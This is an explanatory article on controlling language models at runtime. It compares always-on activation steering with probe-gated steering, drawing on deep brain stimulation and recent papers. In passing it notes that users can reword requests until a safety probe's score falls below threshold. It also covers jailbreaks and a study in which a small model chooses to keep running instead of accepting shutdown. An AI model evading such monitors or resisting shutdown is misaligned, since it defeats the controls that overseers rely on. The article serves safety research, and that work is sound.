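# Closed-loop versus fixed interventions for controlling AI model behaviour at runtime

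## What is being compared, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model produces text through a long series of calculations, and its operator can change the numbers partway through. This technique, called activation steering, can make the model refuse more requests or answer in Chinese instead of English. It requires no retraining, and its effect ends when the operator switches it off.

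An operator can leave such an edit on permanently, at the same strength whatever state the model is in. This is called a fixed intervention. In a triggered intervention, the operator fits a detector to the model's internal values and applies the edit only when the detector's score crosses a threshold. This leaves the model alone most of the time, but it depends on a detector that can fail, which a fixed intervention doesn't need.

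The choice between fixed and closed-loop interventions arose earlier in medicine. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other disorders, usually delivers constant electrical pulses, but a newer form adjusts the pulses in response to a signal from the patient's brain. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into movement or text, have long had problems with detectors that become less accurate over time.

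### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. These numbers are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

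*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main pathway through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so information persists until a later layer removes it. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's.

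Steering works because later layers process a vector an engineer adds to the stream just as they process the output of earlier layers, and because an edit to one token can influence the tokens after it.

### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a direction in activation space, and engineers usually find it by contrast. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a plain worked case. The study had 100 items, on some of which the model's response had derailed. Using half of the items, it averaged the activations for the derailing ones at the point where the response begins, subtracted the average for the others, and scaled the difference to length one. On the test prompts it then added this vector v to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token:

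h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. A run with α = 0 served as the control.

The contrast has to isolate the behaviour from everything else in the text. To get a vector for refusal, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both sides of a pair have the same subject matter, so the main difference is the refusal. They extracted the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line of greatest variation, whereas *From Behavior to Mechanism* subtracted means. Choosing the strength, α, still takes trial and error, because too large a value makes the text incoherent and too small a value has little effect.

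A probe works in the same space but produces a number. The standard linear probe, as *Agent MechSuits* (2026) defines it for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, is

g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimated probability that the state is harmful. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on activations labelled harmful or benign until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The gate is the rule, in the simplest case a threshold, that turns this score into an intervention.

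Since w is a direction, it can also serve as the steering vector, and *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way. Adding αv changes the sum inside the probe by α(w·v), whether or not the model's behaviour improves. A fall in the probe's score at the edited layer is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked, and someone has to check the model's output.

### How good is a detector?

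Any threshold can produce two kinds of mistake. A false trigger is an intervention in a safe state, and a missed trigger is a risky state that doesn't set off an intervention. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of risky cases in which the detector fires, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases in which it fires. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

The AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR across all thresholds, and it summarises the probe's quality in one number. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen risky case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

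AUROC does not depend on how common risky cases are. That makes it handy for comparing probes and a poor guide to deployment, where the operator wants to know what share of the triggers will be correct. This share is the precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate π, the share of all cases in which the risky state is present:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Results from Lee and colleagues show how much precision depends on the base rate. With their gate in place, Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model, refused 83.3% of 450 harmful test prompts and 2.4% of 500 harmless ones. If each refusal counts as a trigger, precision on this test set, where nearly half the prompts are harmful, is about 97%. This is a rough reading, because the unsteered model already refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts and 1.0% of the harmless ones. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful and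 the gated model's refusal rates stayed the same, it would refuse about 83 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones out of 100,000, and precision would drop to 3.4%.

An FPR per token is also different from an FPR per answer. If errors were independent across tokens, an FPR of 0.1% per token would give a 63% chance of at least one false trigger in a 1,000-token answer. The true figure will usually be lower, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and so their errors are not independent.

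The duty cycle is the share of tokens, steps or time during which the intervention is on. An always-on edit has a duty cycle of 100%. A gate that cuts this to 10% will probably do less collateral damage however inaccurate its probe is, because it intervenes less often. Testing whether the probe contributes anything therefore requires a rate-matched random gate, a control that intervenes as often as the real gate but at random moments.

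### Four designs

"Fixed" and "closed-loop" suggest a choice between two things. Published methods fall into at least four groups.

| Design | What sets the strength | When the reading happens | Does the edit's effect reach the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A constant chosen in advance | Never | No |
| Gated once on the prompt | A reading of the prompt | Once, before the answer starts | No |
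| Gated afresh at each token | A new reading each time | At every token | Partly, through text already steered |
| Continuously adjusted | The gap between a target and a measured value | At every step | Yes |

The same distinctions apply to home heating. A boiler on a timer runs open loop. A boiler controlled by an outdoor thermometer is feedforward, because it responds to cold weather without any measurement of whether the room got warm. A thermostat in the room closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and using it to control the boiler.

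Fixed interventions differ mainly in which tokens they modify. Contrastive activation addition, a common method that the toolkit *AI Steerability 360* (2026) implements, adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) distinguishes steering only the final prompt token, steering only the generated tokens, and doing both. Steering only the final prompt token still counts as fixed, because whether it happens does not depend on any measurement of the model's state.

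Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, use the prompt to decide whether to intervene. They worked with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and scored outputs against twenty safety principles. For each principle, they averaged the activations of safe and unsafe examples separately to get two centres. The method adds a corrective direction for each principle where a new prompt's activations are sufficiently closer to the unsafe centre than to the safe one. The best-performing configuration does this in a single step, while the model is still processing the prompt.

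The paper says this method "closes the loop between evaluation and control". That is true in one sense, because the categories used to diagnose the failures also define the corrections, but the researchers close that loop before deployment. At runtime the method takes one reading, acts on it and never measures the result, so it is a feedforward gate. Much of the confusion over names probably starts here. Authors call an edit that varies with the input adaptive or dynamic, and it looks like feedback, but feedback in the engineering sense requires measuring what the edit did.

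The prompt can also be a poor basis for deciding when to intervene, because a question does not show whether the model is about to answer it wrongly. Cheng and colleagues ran a truthfulness classifier on the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answering, and found that the scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together for fine decisions. They acknowledge that harmful requests are easier to recognise from the prompt alone. Their method reads the activations after every generated token. When the estimated probability of deviation passes a threshold, it discards roughly the last ten tokens, regenerates them with steering on, and steers the rest of the answer at a strength proportional to the reading. The gate therefore stays on once triggered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that decides separately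 for each token, comparing it with a boundary and correcting it only if it falls on the misaligned side.

Gating at each token partly closes the loop, because earlier interventions affect later probe readings. If the gate fires at one token and the edit changes which word the model picks, that word joins the text and every later activation depends on it. Even if the word stays the same, attention heads in the layers above the edit copy information from the altered stream into the streams of later tokens. But the design has no target for the effect and doesn't compare what the edit did with what it should have done. The rule applies in the same way to a state that steering produced and one that arose by itself.

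Some methods fit more than one group. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes its gate once, at the last prompt token, and reuses that value for the whole answer, but multiplies the gate by a second coefficient that it measures again at every token.

The clearest example of a fully closed loop comes from robotics. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steer a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. To make the arm travel higher, they set a target of twice its initial height. At each timestep, a controller subtracts the measured height from the target to get an error. It then computes a new strength for the edit, up to a fixed cap, from the error, the error's accumulated past and its rate of change. Engineers call this a PID controller,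 for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Babu and colleagues use "open loop" for methods with a fixed coefficient.

Text is harder to measure than the height of an arm. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which concerns an art installation whose prose has to follow a prescribed rise and fall of a storm, uses a probe to estimate wind force in the text. The adaptive version generates several continuations under different steering settings, scores each with the probe and keeps the one closest to the target. This measures the effect of the edits, but only as scored by the probe. The static version has, in the paper's words, "no probe in the loop".

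Using a PID controller does not make an intervention closed-loop at runtime, either. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) calls its design closed-loop and uses the same three terms. But its error is the gap between average activations on two sets of training prompts, and the controller steps from layer to layer through the network, not through a conversation as it happens. It produces a set of steering vectors before deployment, so applying them is a fixed intervention, though a more carefully built one.

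### The medical counterparts

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes in a target area of the brain and connect them to a pulse generator in the chest or on the skull. In continuous DBS, a clinician chooses the settings, which stay fixed until the next adjustment. Adjustments happen every 3 to 12 months, according to *Advances in closed-loop deep brain stimulation devices*. Adaptive DBS also records brain activity. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, Marks, Piper and colleagues divide such a system into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor detects a biomarker, such as the strength of the beta rhythm in Parkinson's disease, and corresponds to the probe. The controller holds the rule for changing the stimulation and corresponds to the gate. The electrical pulses correspond to the steering vector, and their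 amplitude to α. Even a simple on-off rule creates a feedback loop, because the pulses alter the brain activity that the electrodes continue to record.

A brain-computer interface records neural activity, often through electrodes in or on the cortex, and a decoder turns it into text, speech, or the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. Many users have paralysis. The decoder corresponds to the probe, and a rule for when its output counts, such as a threshold for registering a click, corresponds to the gate. Most of these devices contain nothing like a steering vector, since they act on a computer and not on the brain. The user closes the loop by watching the cursor and correcting course. Brain-computer interfaces are therefore relevant to the reading half of the problem, especially to drift, the change over time in the signals a detector reads or in their relation to behaviour. They are much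 less informative about what happens when an intervention disturbs its own source signal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's internal activity is far easier to measure than a brain's. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, points out that one can record every neuron in such a network without noise, for any number of inputs, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. The signals in DBS measure only microvolts. Marks and colleagues report that they are contaminated by heartbeats, movement and the stimulation pulses themselves, as well as by rhythms that shift the normal range over a day or several days. Measurement noise can therefore cause some of an adaptive stimulator's errors, but not a probe's. A probe errs because its labels were poor or because the direction it learned tracks the behaviour only loosely.

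A researcher can also run a model twice from the same state, with and without the edit, and attribute the difference to the edit, which a neurologist cannot do with a patient. Exact replay takes some care, though. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. The main reason, in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. Exact replay therefore requires control over both the model and how it is served. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used its α = 0 run partly to check for a mismatch between the weights it was steering and the system that had produced the original responses.

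Unlike patients with implants, some users of language models try to defeat the safeguards, and they can keep rewording a request until the probe's score falls below the threshold. The missed-trigger rate in a clinical trial is measured when nobody is trying to defeat the device, and a rate measured on ordinary prompts has the same limitation.

Base rates probably differ as well. People receive a stimulator because they have symptoms, often for much of the day, whereas most conversations with a deployed model contain nothing risky. By the precision formula, a detector with a moderate false-positive rate could raise mostly correct alarms in a patient and mostly false ones in a chatbot, even if its error rates were the same in both.

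## The case for fixed intervention

A fixed intervention is the simplest way to avoid a detector's mistakes, because it is always on and needs no detector. It can't fail to activate when it's needed, and users can't switch it off by rewording a request. The operator also doesn't have to refit a probe as the mix of requests changes. Continuous deep brain stimulation has the same advantage, since its pulses don't depend on a sensor reading the brain correctly.

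A triggered intervention can fail because the probe misses a case or because the edit itself doesn't work. Suppose an edit prevents 90% of harmful answers while it is on, and a probe catches 90% of the cases that would lead to one. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the triggered version prevents 81% of harmful answers and the fixed version prevents 90%. This calculation slightly favours the fixed version because it assumes both versions are equally strong. An edit that affects every answer will often have to be weaker than one that affects only a few.

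### One system, with no threshold to cross

A fixed edit leaves the operator with one system to test. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to giving the model one more bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare fixed steering vectors with edits that vary with the input. Another always-on edit removes a direction d from the activations, and an engineer can build it into the model by replacing a weight matrix W with W − ddᵀW. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that this adds no computation at runtime, but that a constant offset can't be built into a weight matrix in the same way.

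With a fixed intervention, the operator can test the model in exactly the form users will get. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, similarly sets the steering strength once on calibration data and keeps it for every later test, including the stress tests.

An operator can also test a gated model and its gate together, but the model is steered only when the gate fires. If the gate fires on one prompt in a thousand, a benchmark of 1,500 questions will exercise the edit once or twice and show almost nothing about its side effects. The operator could force the gate open for the test, but would then have to test the switching separately. An always-on edit affects every question, so an ordinary benchmark measures its side effects directly.

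Fixed edits also treat similar inputs alike. If two prompts have nearly identical activations, h₁ and h₂, a fixed edit adds αv to both and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If a gate fires only on the first, the difference becomes h₁ − h₂ + αv, and two almost identical requests may get visibly different answers. A gate that raises the strength gradually avoids this jump, so this argument applies only to hard thresholds.

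Finally, a fixed edit applies even in situations that nobody anticipated, whereas a probe may give a low score to a kind of risk that was missing from its training examples. But the edit may not help in such situations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing model behaviour on two Gemma 2 models, and tested how well the effects carried over from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector on the smaller model, the gain in the target concept stayed at about 0.31 on a two-point scale. But the loss of relevance to the user's instruction more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61, as did the loss of fluency, from 0.26 to 0.58. A new kind of attack would also be a bigger change than a new language.

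### Choosing the vector, the layer and the strength

In the fixed rule, h′ = h + αv, the operator chooses the vector v, the layer and the strength α before deployment and uses the same three for every input.

How well v works depends a good deal on the examples used to build it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering rule the same and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. With each vector at its best layer and strength, vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour had an average success rate of 48% across three models, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. The useful signal seems to occur just before the model produces the behaviour.

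A raw value of α means little by itself, because activations grow and shrink with depth and differ between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one value could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It therefore uses

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. An α of 0.1 then always means a push one tenth as long as the activation it modifies.

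In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed the effect of increasing the steering strength α in a simplified model where each concept has its own set of words, and checked the predictions on eleven language models. As α increases, the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls, and words outside the target concept peak earlier than words belonging to it. This leaves a range of strengths in which the target concept is more likely and the text is still normal. At very high strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. They suggest first finding the largest strength that doesn't cause this breakdown, then searching below it for the value that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

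### A protocol for choosing a setting and freezing it

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied a similar idea and added a strict final test. The study used contrastive activation addition on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The seven behaviours studied were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AI systems. The procedure had four steps.

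1. Build the vectors. For each behaviour and layer, Raj averaged the activation differences between answers that showed the behaviour and matched answers that showed its opposite. Separate examples were kept back for validation and for the final test.
2. Choose the layer on behaviour alone. The measure was the probability that the model gave to the behaviour-matching answer out of two. Raj tried every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, took the nine layers around the most responsive one, and tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each. The layer with the largest combined gain in both directions won.
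3. Choose the strength under a budget for lost capability. At the chosen layer, Raj measured accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength was acceptable if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj then took the acceptable strength with the largest behavioural gain, and kept the unsteered model (α = 0) if no other strength was both acceptable and useful.
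4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new data. A setting survived if the behavioural gain was reliably above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget. A failure never led to a second choice.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) made 56 combinations at each budget.

| Budget for lost accuracy | Nonzero settings chosen | Survived the final test | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
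|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The behavioural effects were stable. Across the distinct nonzero settings, steering moved the probability of the chosen answer by 12.5 percentage points on the validation data and 12.4 on the new data, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 kept their accuracy.

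Some of those failures may be due to noise. If an edit changed one answer in twenty, for better as often as for worse, the true loss would be zero. But with 1,500 questions, the lower confidence bound would still be roughly one point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to sample size. The 3-point result is more informative, and it means that more than a quarter of the settings that looked acceptable at selection failed when retested.

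Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on tasks not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. This average is imprecise because each of the 56 conditions used only 64 questions, and only 14 conditions showed a clear drop individually. Perplexity on WikiText-2, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and stronger edits generally did more damage.

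The most awkward results came from free-form writing, where a language model graded answers from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour they showed. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. The same hallucination vectors had worked as intended in seven of eight conditions on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, Llama 3.1 also produced answers that never ended. Nobody checked the grader against human judges, so the small differences should be read with caution. Still, an operator who relied on multiple-choice tests could have deployed an anti-hallucination edit that did not help in ordinary conversation.

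This qualifies the argument from testability. Because the settings were frozen, Raj could find these problems before deployment by running more tests. Passing the first three benchmarks had given no warning of them.

### Where a constant strength goes wrong

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 target concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. They labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). As the strength increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The average success rate across all strengths was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. The same strength could be too weak for some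 combinations of prompt and concept and too strong for others.

Fan and colleagues found that the workable range of strengths varied greatly between concepts, models and types of vector, but less between prompts. An operator knows the concept, model and vector before deployment and can tune the strength to them; only the prompt changes afterwards. The low success rates are therefore weaker evidence against fixed steering than they appear, although no single value of α can accommodate the remaining variation between prompts.

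A fixed steering vector that works on average may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs, according to earlier findings described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026). Braun's own experiments covered 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the example pairs used to build the vector all pointed in similar directions, and where the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. An operator can check both before deployment and drop the behaviours that look unsuitable. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer to steer also varies between inputs, whereas standard methods use the same layer for all of them.

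Another worry is how far steering moves a model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They also made a second version of each prompt with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The difference between a model's activations on the two versions shows how far the activations naturally move when the task is clear. They then tried to restore the task in the shuffled prompts with a steering vector, and compared the result with that of copying in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

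| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Median natural change (length) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Effective steering vector (length) | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full size, relative to copying | 54% | 82% |
| Effect when shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Copying in the correct activation at only the chosen layer also did almost nothing. Successful steering in these cases did not recreate the state the model would normally reach. In Qwen, vectors built for other purposes worked about as well as the intended one when scaled to the same length, so part of the effect had little to do with the task. An always-on edit of this kind would hold a model well outside its usual range on every input, including harmless ones.

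The researchers chose these two cases, one task and one layer per model, because steering worked well there. The natural change is also a strict standard of comparison, because the two prompts differ only in how the examples are paired. A push 77 times as long as that change isn't necessarily 77 times as long as the activation.

### The reply: a small, validated dose

Defenders of fixed steering can answer that nobody has to use such large vectors. The best theoretical support comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who show that for small strengths the model's average prediction loss grows as

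ΔL ≈ cα²

where c is never negative. The formula has no term proportional to α because a well-trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, and the curve is flat at the bottom. Halving the dose therefore cuts the cost to a quarter. All eleven language models showed this U shape around zero.

As an edit gets weaker, its benefit appears to shrink more slowly than its harm. In the Qwen experiment by Shih and colleagues, a vector 77 times shorter had about one 78th of the effect, so the effect was almost exactly proportional to the length. In Llama, the effect fell somewhat faster than the length. If the benefit is roughly proportional to the edit's strength, α, and the harm to α², a weak enough edit will always do more good than harm on average. Yang and colleagues also found weak edits that improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains.

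But even a favourable ratio can leave too little benefit to matter. At the 1-point budget, Raj found no strength that was both useful and acceptable in 32 of 56 combinations. The smallest nonzero strength in that search was 0.5. Weaker strengths might have passed, but their behavioural effects would probably have been smaller.

Putting an instruction in front of every request is a simpler alternative to fixed steering, and it doesn't need a detector either. The steering methods that Yang and colleagues tested could produce more of the target concept than their prompting baseline, but only with more side effects. They mainly measured whether answers to ordinary instructions expressed the concept, so the comparison doesn't show which method better resists users who try to override it.

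The small-dose argument is weakest for rare failures. Suppose a share π of cases is risky, a failure does harm H, the edit lowers the chance of failure in a risky case by bα, and it costs cα² in every case. The average net benefit is

πHbα − cα²

which is greatest at α = πHb/2c, where it equals (πHb)²/4c. If the failure becomes ten times rarer and no more harmful, the best constant dose is ten times weaker and the net benefit is a hundred times smaller. With a perfect detector the cost would arise only in the risky cases, the best dose would stay the same, and the benefit would fall only tenfold.

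## The case for triggered intervention

Most requests to a deployed model are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is risky, a fixed edit also acts on the 999 harmless ones, so almost all of its side effects fall on people who gain nothing from it. The operator has to keep the edit weak enough to limit those side effects, which may leave it too weak for the risky prompt. A gate that applies the edit only when it detects risk lets the operator choose a strength suited to risky prompts.

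In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a refusal vector without a gate, applying it to every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B then resisted 100% of their jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 48%. But it answered only 4% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%, and its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 81% to 65%. Lee and colleagues report that a small Qwen model with an always-on refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro. A weaker vector would have done less damage, but it would probably have stopped fewer jailbreaks too.

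### What a gate is worth

The average net benefit of a fixed edit was πHbα − cα², the harm it prevents minus the cost of its side effects. A gate multiplies the benefit by its true-positive rate, because missed cases get no help. It multiplies the cost by its duty cycle D, because the cost arises only while the edit is on:

πHb · TPR · α − cDα²

When each design is used at its best strength, the gated edit has TPR²/D times the net benefit of the fixed edit, where TPR is the gate's true-positive rate and D is its duty cycle. The gate is therefore worth having if TPR² is greater than D.

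Suppose one prompt in a thousand is risky, and a gate catches 90% of risky prompts and fires on 1% of safe ones. Its duty cycle, D, is then about 1.1%, and its advantage over a fixed edit is about 74-fold. More than nine in ten of its triggers would be false, but it would still do better than the fixed edit because it leaves almost 99% of traffic alone. A random gate that fires equally often would do worse than the fixed edit, because its true-positive rate would be only D, which reduces the advantage factor to D, or about 0.011.

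The 74-fold figure overstates the gate's advantage. It depends on the operator making the edit about 83 times stronger, but at a much lower strength the edit would already have no failures left to prevent, and its side effects would no longer follow the simple square law. The formula also treats a wrongly refused request as no worse than any other edited answer. Extra strength can't make up for missed triggers either. If a probe catches 90% of the risky cases, the edit isn't applied to the other 10%. Still, when risky cases are rare, the advantage is large enough that the gate would remain better even after a substantial reduction in the estimate.

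### A switch that stays on

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests, and comes from contrasting examples in much the same way. The rule is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The result measures how well the activation lines up with c. The step function f equals 1 if this score passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function, which compresses large values, to the projection before comparing it with h.

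The researchers set up the gate using 4,050 generated harmful prompts across 45 categories, each matched with a harmless instruction. They then searched over layers, thresholds and whether to fire above or below the threshold, and kept the combination with the best F1 score, which balances missed triggers against false ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate reads layer 7 and fires when the score falls below 0.048. Half of the prompts in this search were harmful, so an operator who expects one harmful prompt in a thousand would probably want a stricter threshold.

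Once the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step. This suits refusal, because a refusal is useless if the model goes on to comply partway through. But one false trigger affects the rest of the answer. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, CAST scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems, apparently because its gate misclassified them as malicious prompts.

CAST can also express rules that a single constant vector can't. Lee and colleagues combined conditions so that a model refused both prompts about hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They also reversed the comparison so that a model refused everything except one permitted subject.

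The reversed rule partly addresses the objection that a probe will miss risks absent from its training examples, because a gate that fires unless it detects a permitted subject needs no examples of the new risk. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such rules also blocked four kinds of request that the condition vectors didn't cover, including gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. But the rule only suits narrow products, such as a health assistant, because a general chatbot has no short list of permitted subjects.

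### Matching the push to the reading

A step function treats a score just over the threshold like a very high one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead use the probe's probability g(h) as the strength. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering edit T:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

If T adds αv, this simplifies to h′ = h + g(h)αv. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90% of αv, and one with a probability of 0.02 gets 2%. Because the probability never reaches zero, the duty cycle is 100%, so the average strength is a better measure of how much this gate intervenes.

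DSAS needs three sets of examples, each with 32 sentences in the toxicity experiments. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set contains neutral text that the edit should leave alone. The researchers fit a probe at each layer to separate source from control, and use the target set only for the edit. They train the probe on activations averaged over whole sentences, because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, but at runtime it scores one token at a time.

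In a small demonstration, a gate allowed a stronger correction. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. Without the gate, at strength 1, two of the three steering methods turned the story into a passage about computer code. With the gate, at strength 2, all three continued the story. This evidence consists of a few sample outputs, not a measured rate.

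Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also argue that the method fails gracefully. If a probe can't tell the two sets apart, its outputs stay near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength. This is safer than switching steering off, but it loses the selectivity that justified adding a probe.

A gated intervention can also use the smallest strength that works. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests this on a very small model that has to choose between accepting a shutdown and continuing to run. When a classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model chooses to continue, the procedure tries five steering strengths in increasing order. It keeps the first that changes the answer without making a valid answer much less likely. If none works, it keeps the original output. On new scenarios, the classifier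 had a recall of 75% and a precision of 90%, and its eight false triggers changed no answers. But steering changed the model's choice in only two of the 96 shutdown scenarios, and in each of them only when the options came in one particular order.

Another way to set the strength is to measure how far a token has strayed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduced two rules of this kind. Let v̂ be the steering direction scaled to length one, and let p = h·v̂ be the token's projection, meaning its position along that direction. The boundary m is the position at which a probe gives a probability of 0.5. Both rules leave a token alone if p is at or above m. Below m, they do the following:

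- Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to a chosen position on the aligned side: h′ = h + (μ₊ + αs₊ − p)v̂. Here μ₊ and s₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the aligned examples' projections.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the token across the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v̂. At α = 1 it lands as far above the boundary as it started below, and a larger α takes it further.

The same fitted probe supplies both the boundary and the direction, so the operator has no separate threshold to tune. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes leaving these rules on permanently as a "lightweight safety net", which could correct a misaligned state whether it came from a prompt, later training or the situation. A fixed edit could also correct misaligned states that a filter reading only prompts would miss, but it changes tokens that were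 already fine as well.

How often the gate fires depends on where the activations for ordinary text lie relative to the probe's boundary. The honesty probe was trained on honest and dishonest answers, with no neutral text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for ordinary benchmark prompts lay around or below the honesty boundary, so the gate fired on text unrelated to honesty. DSAS includes a control set to prevent this kind of mistake.

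### Making the edit itself more selective

Even where a token needs correction, much of a steering vector may be beside the point. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and many of them carry little information about the behaviour. GAPS, a method from Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, adds two gates that work on single dimensions:

h′ = h + α g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

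The symbol ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The token-level gate g(h) can come from CAST or DSAS. Each entry of m_sep and m_post is 0 or 1, so the edit changes a dimension only if both vectors have a 1 for it.

The researchers fix the separability gate, m_sep, before deployment. For each dimension, they calculate an AUROC, which measures how well that dimension's value alone separates wanted from unwanted examples. They keep the dimension only if its AUROC is more than seven standard deviations from the 0.5 expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, this means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. Low AUROCs count too, because a dimension's value can be lower in unwanted examples.

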